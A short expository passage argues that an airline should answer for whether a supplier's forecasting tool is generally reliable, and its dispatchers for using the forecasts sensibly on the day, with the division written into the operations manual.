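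The airline chose the tool, and it can demand test results from the supplier and compare thousands of forecasts with what happened. A dispatcher sees a few flights a day and rarely learns how the forecasts turned out. It would therefore be reasonable to hold the airline responsible for whether a forecast is generally good enough to use, and the dispatcher for using it sensibly on the day. An airline could write this division into its operations manual by stating which forecasts dispatchers may rely on, in what weather, and how much delay fuel they must load regardless of the prediction.
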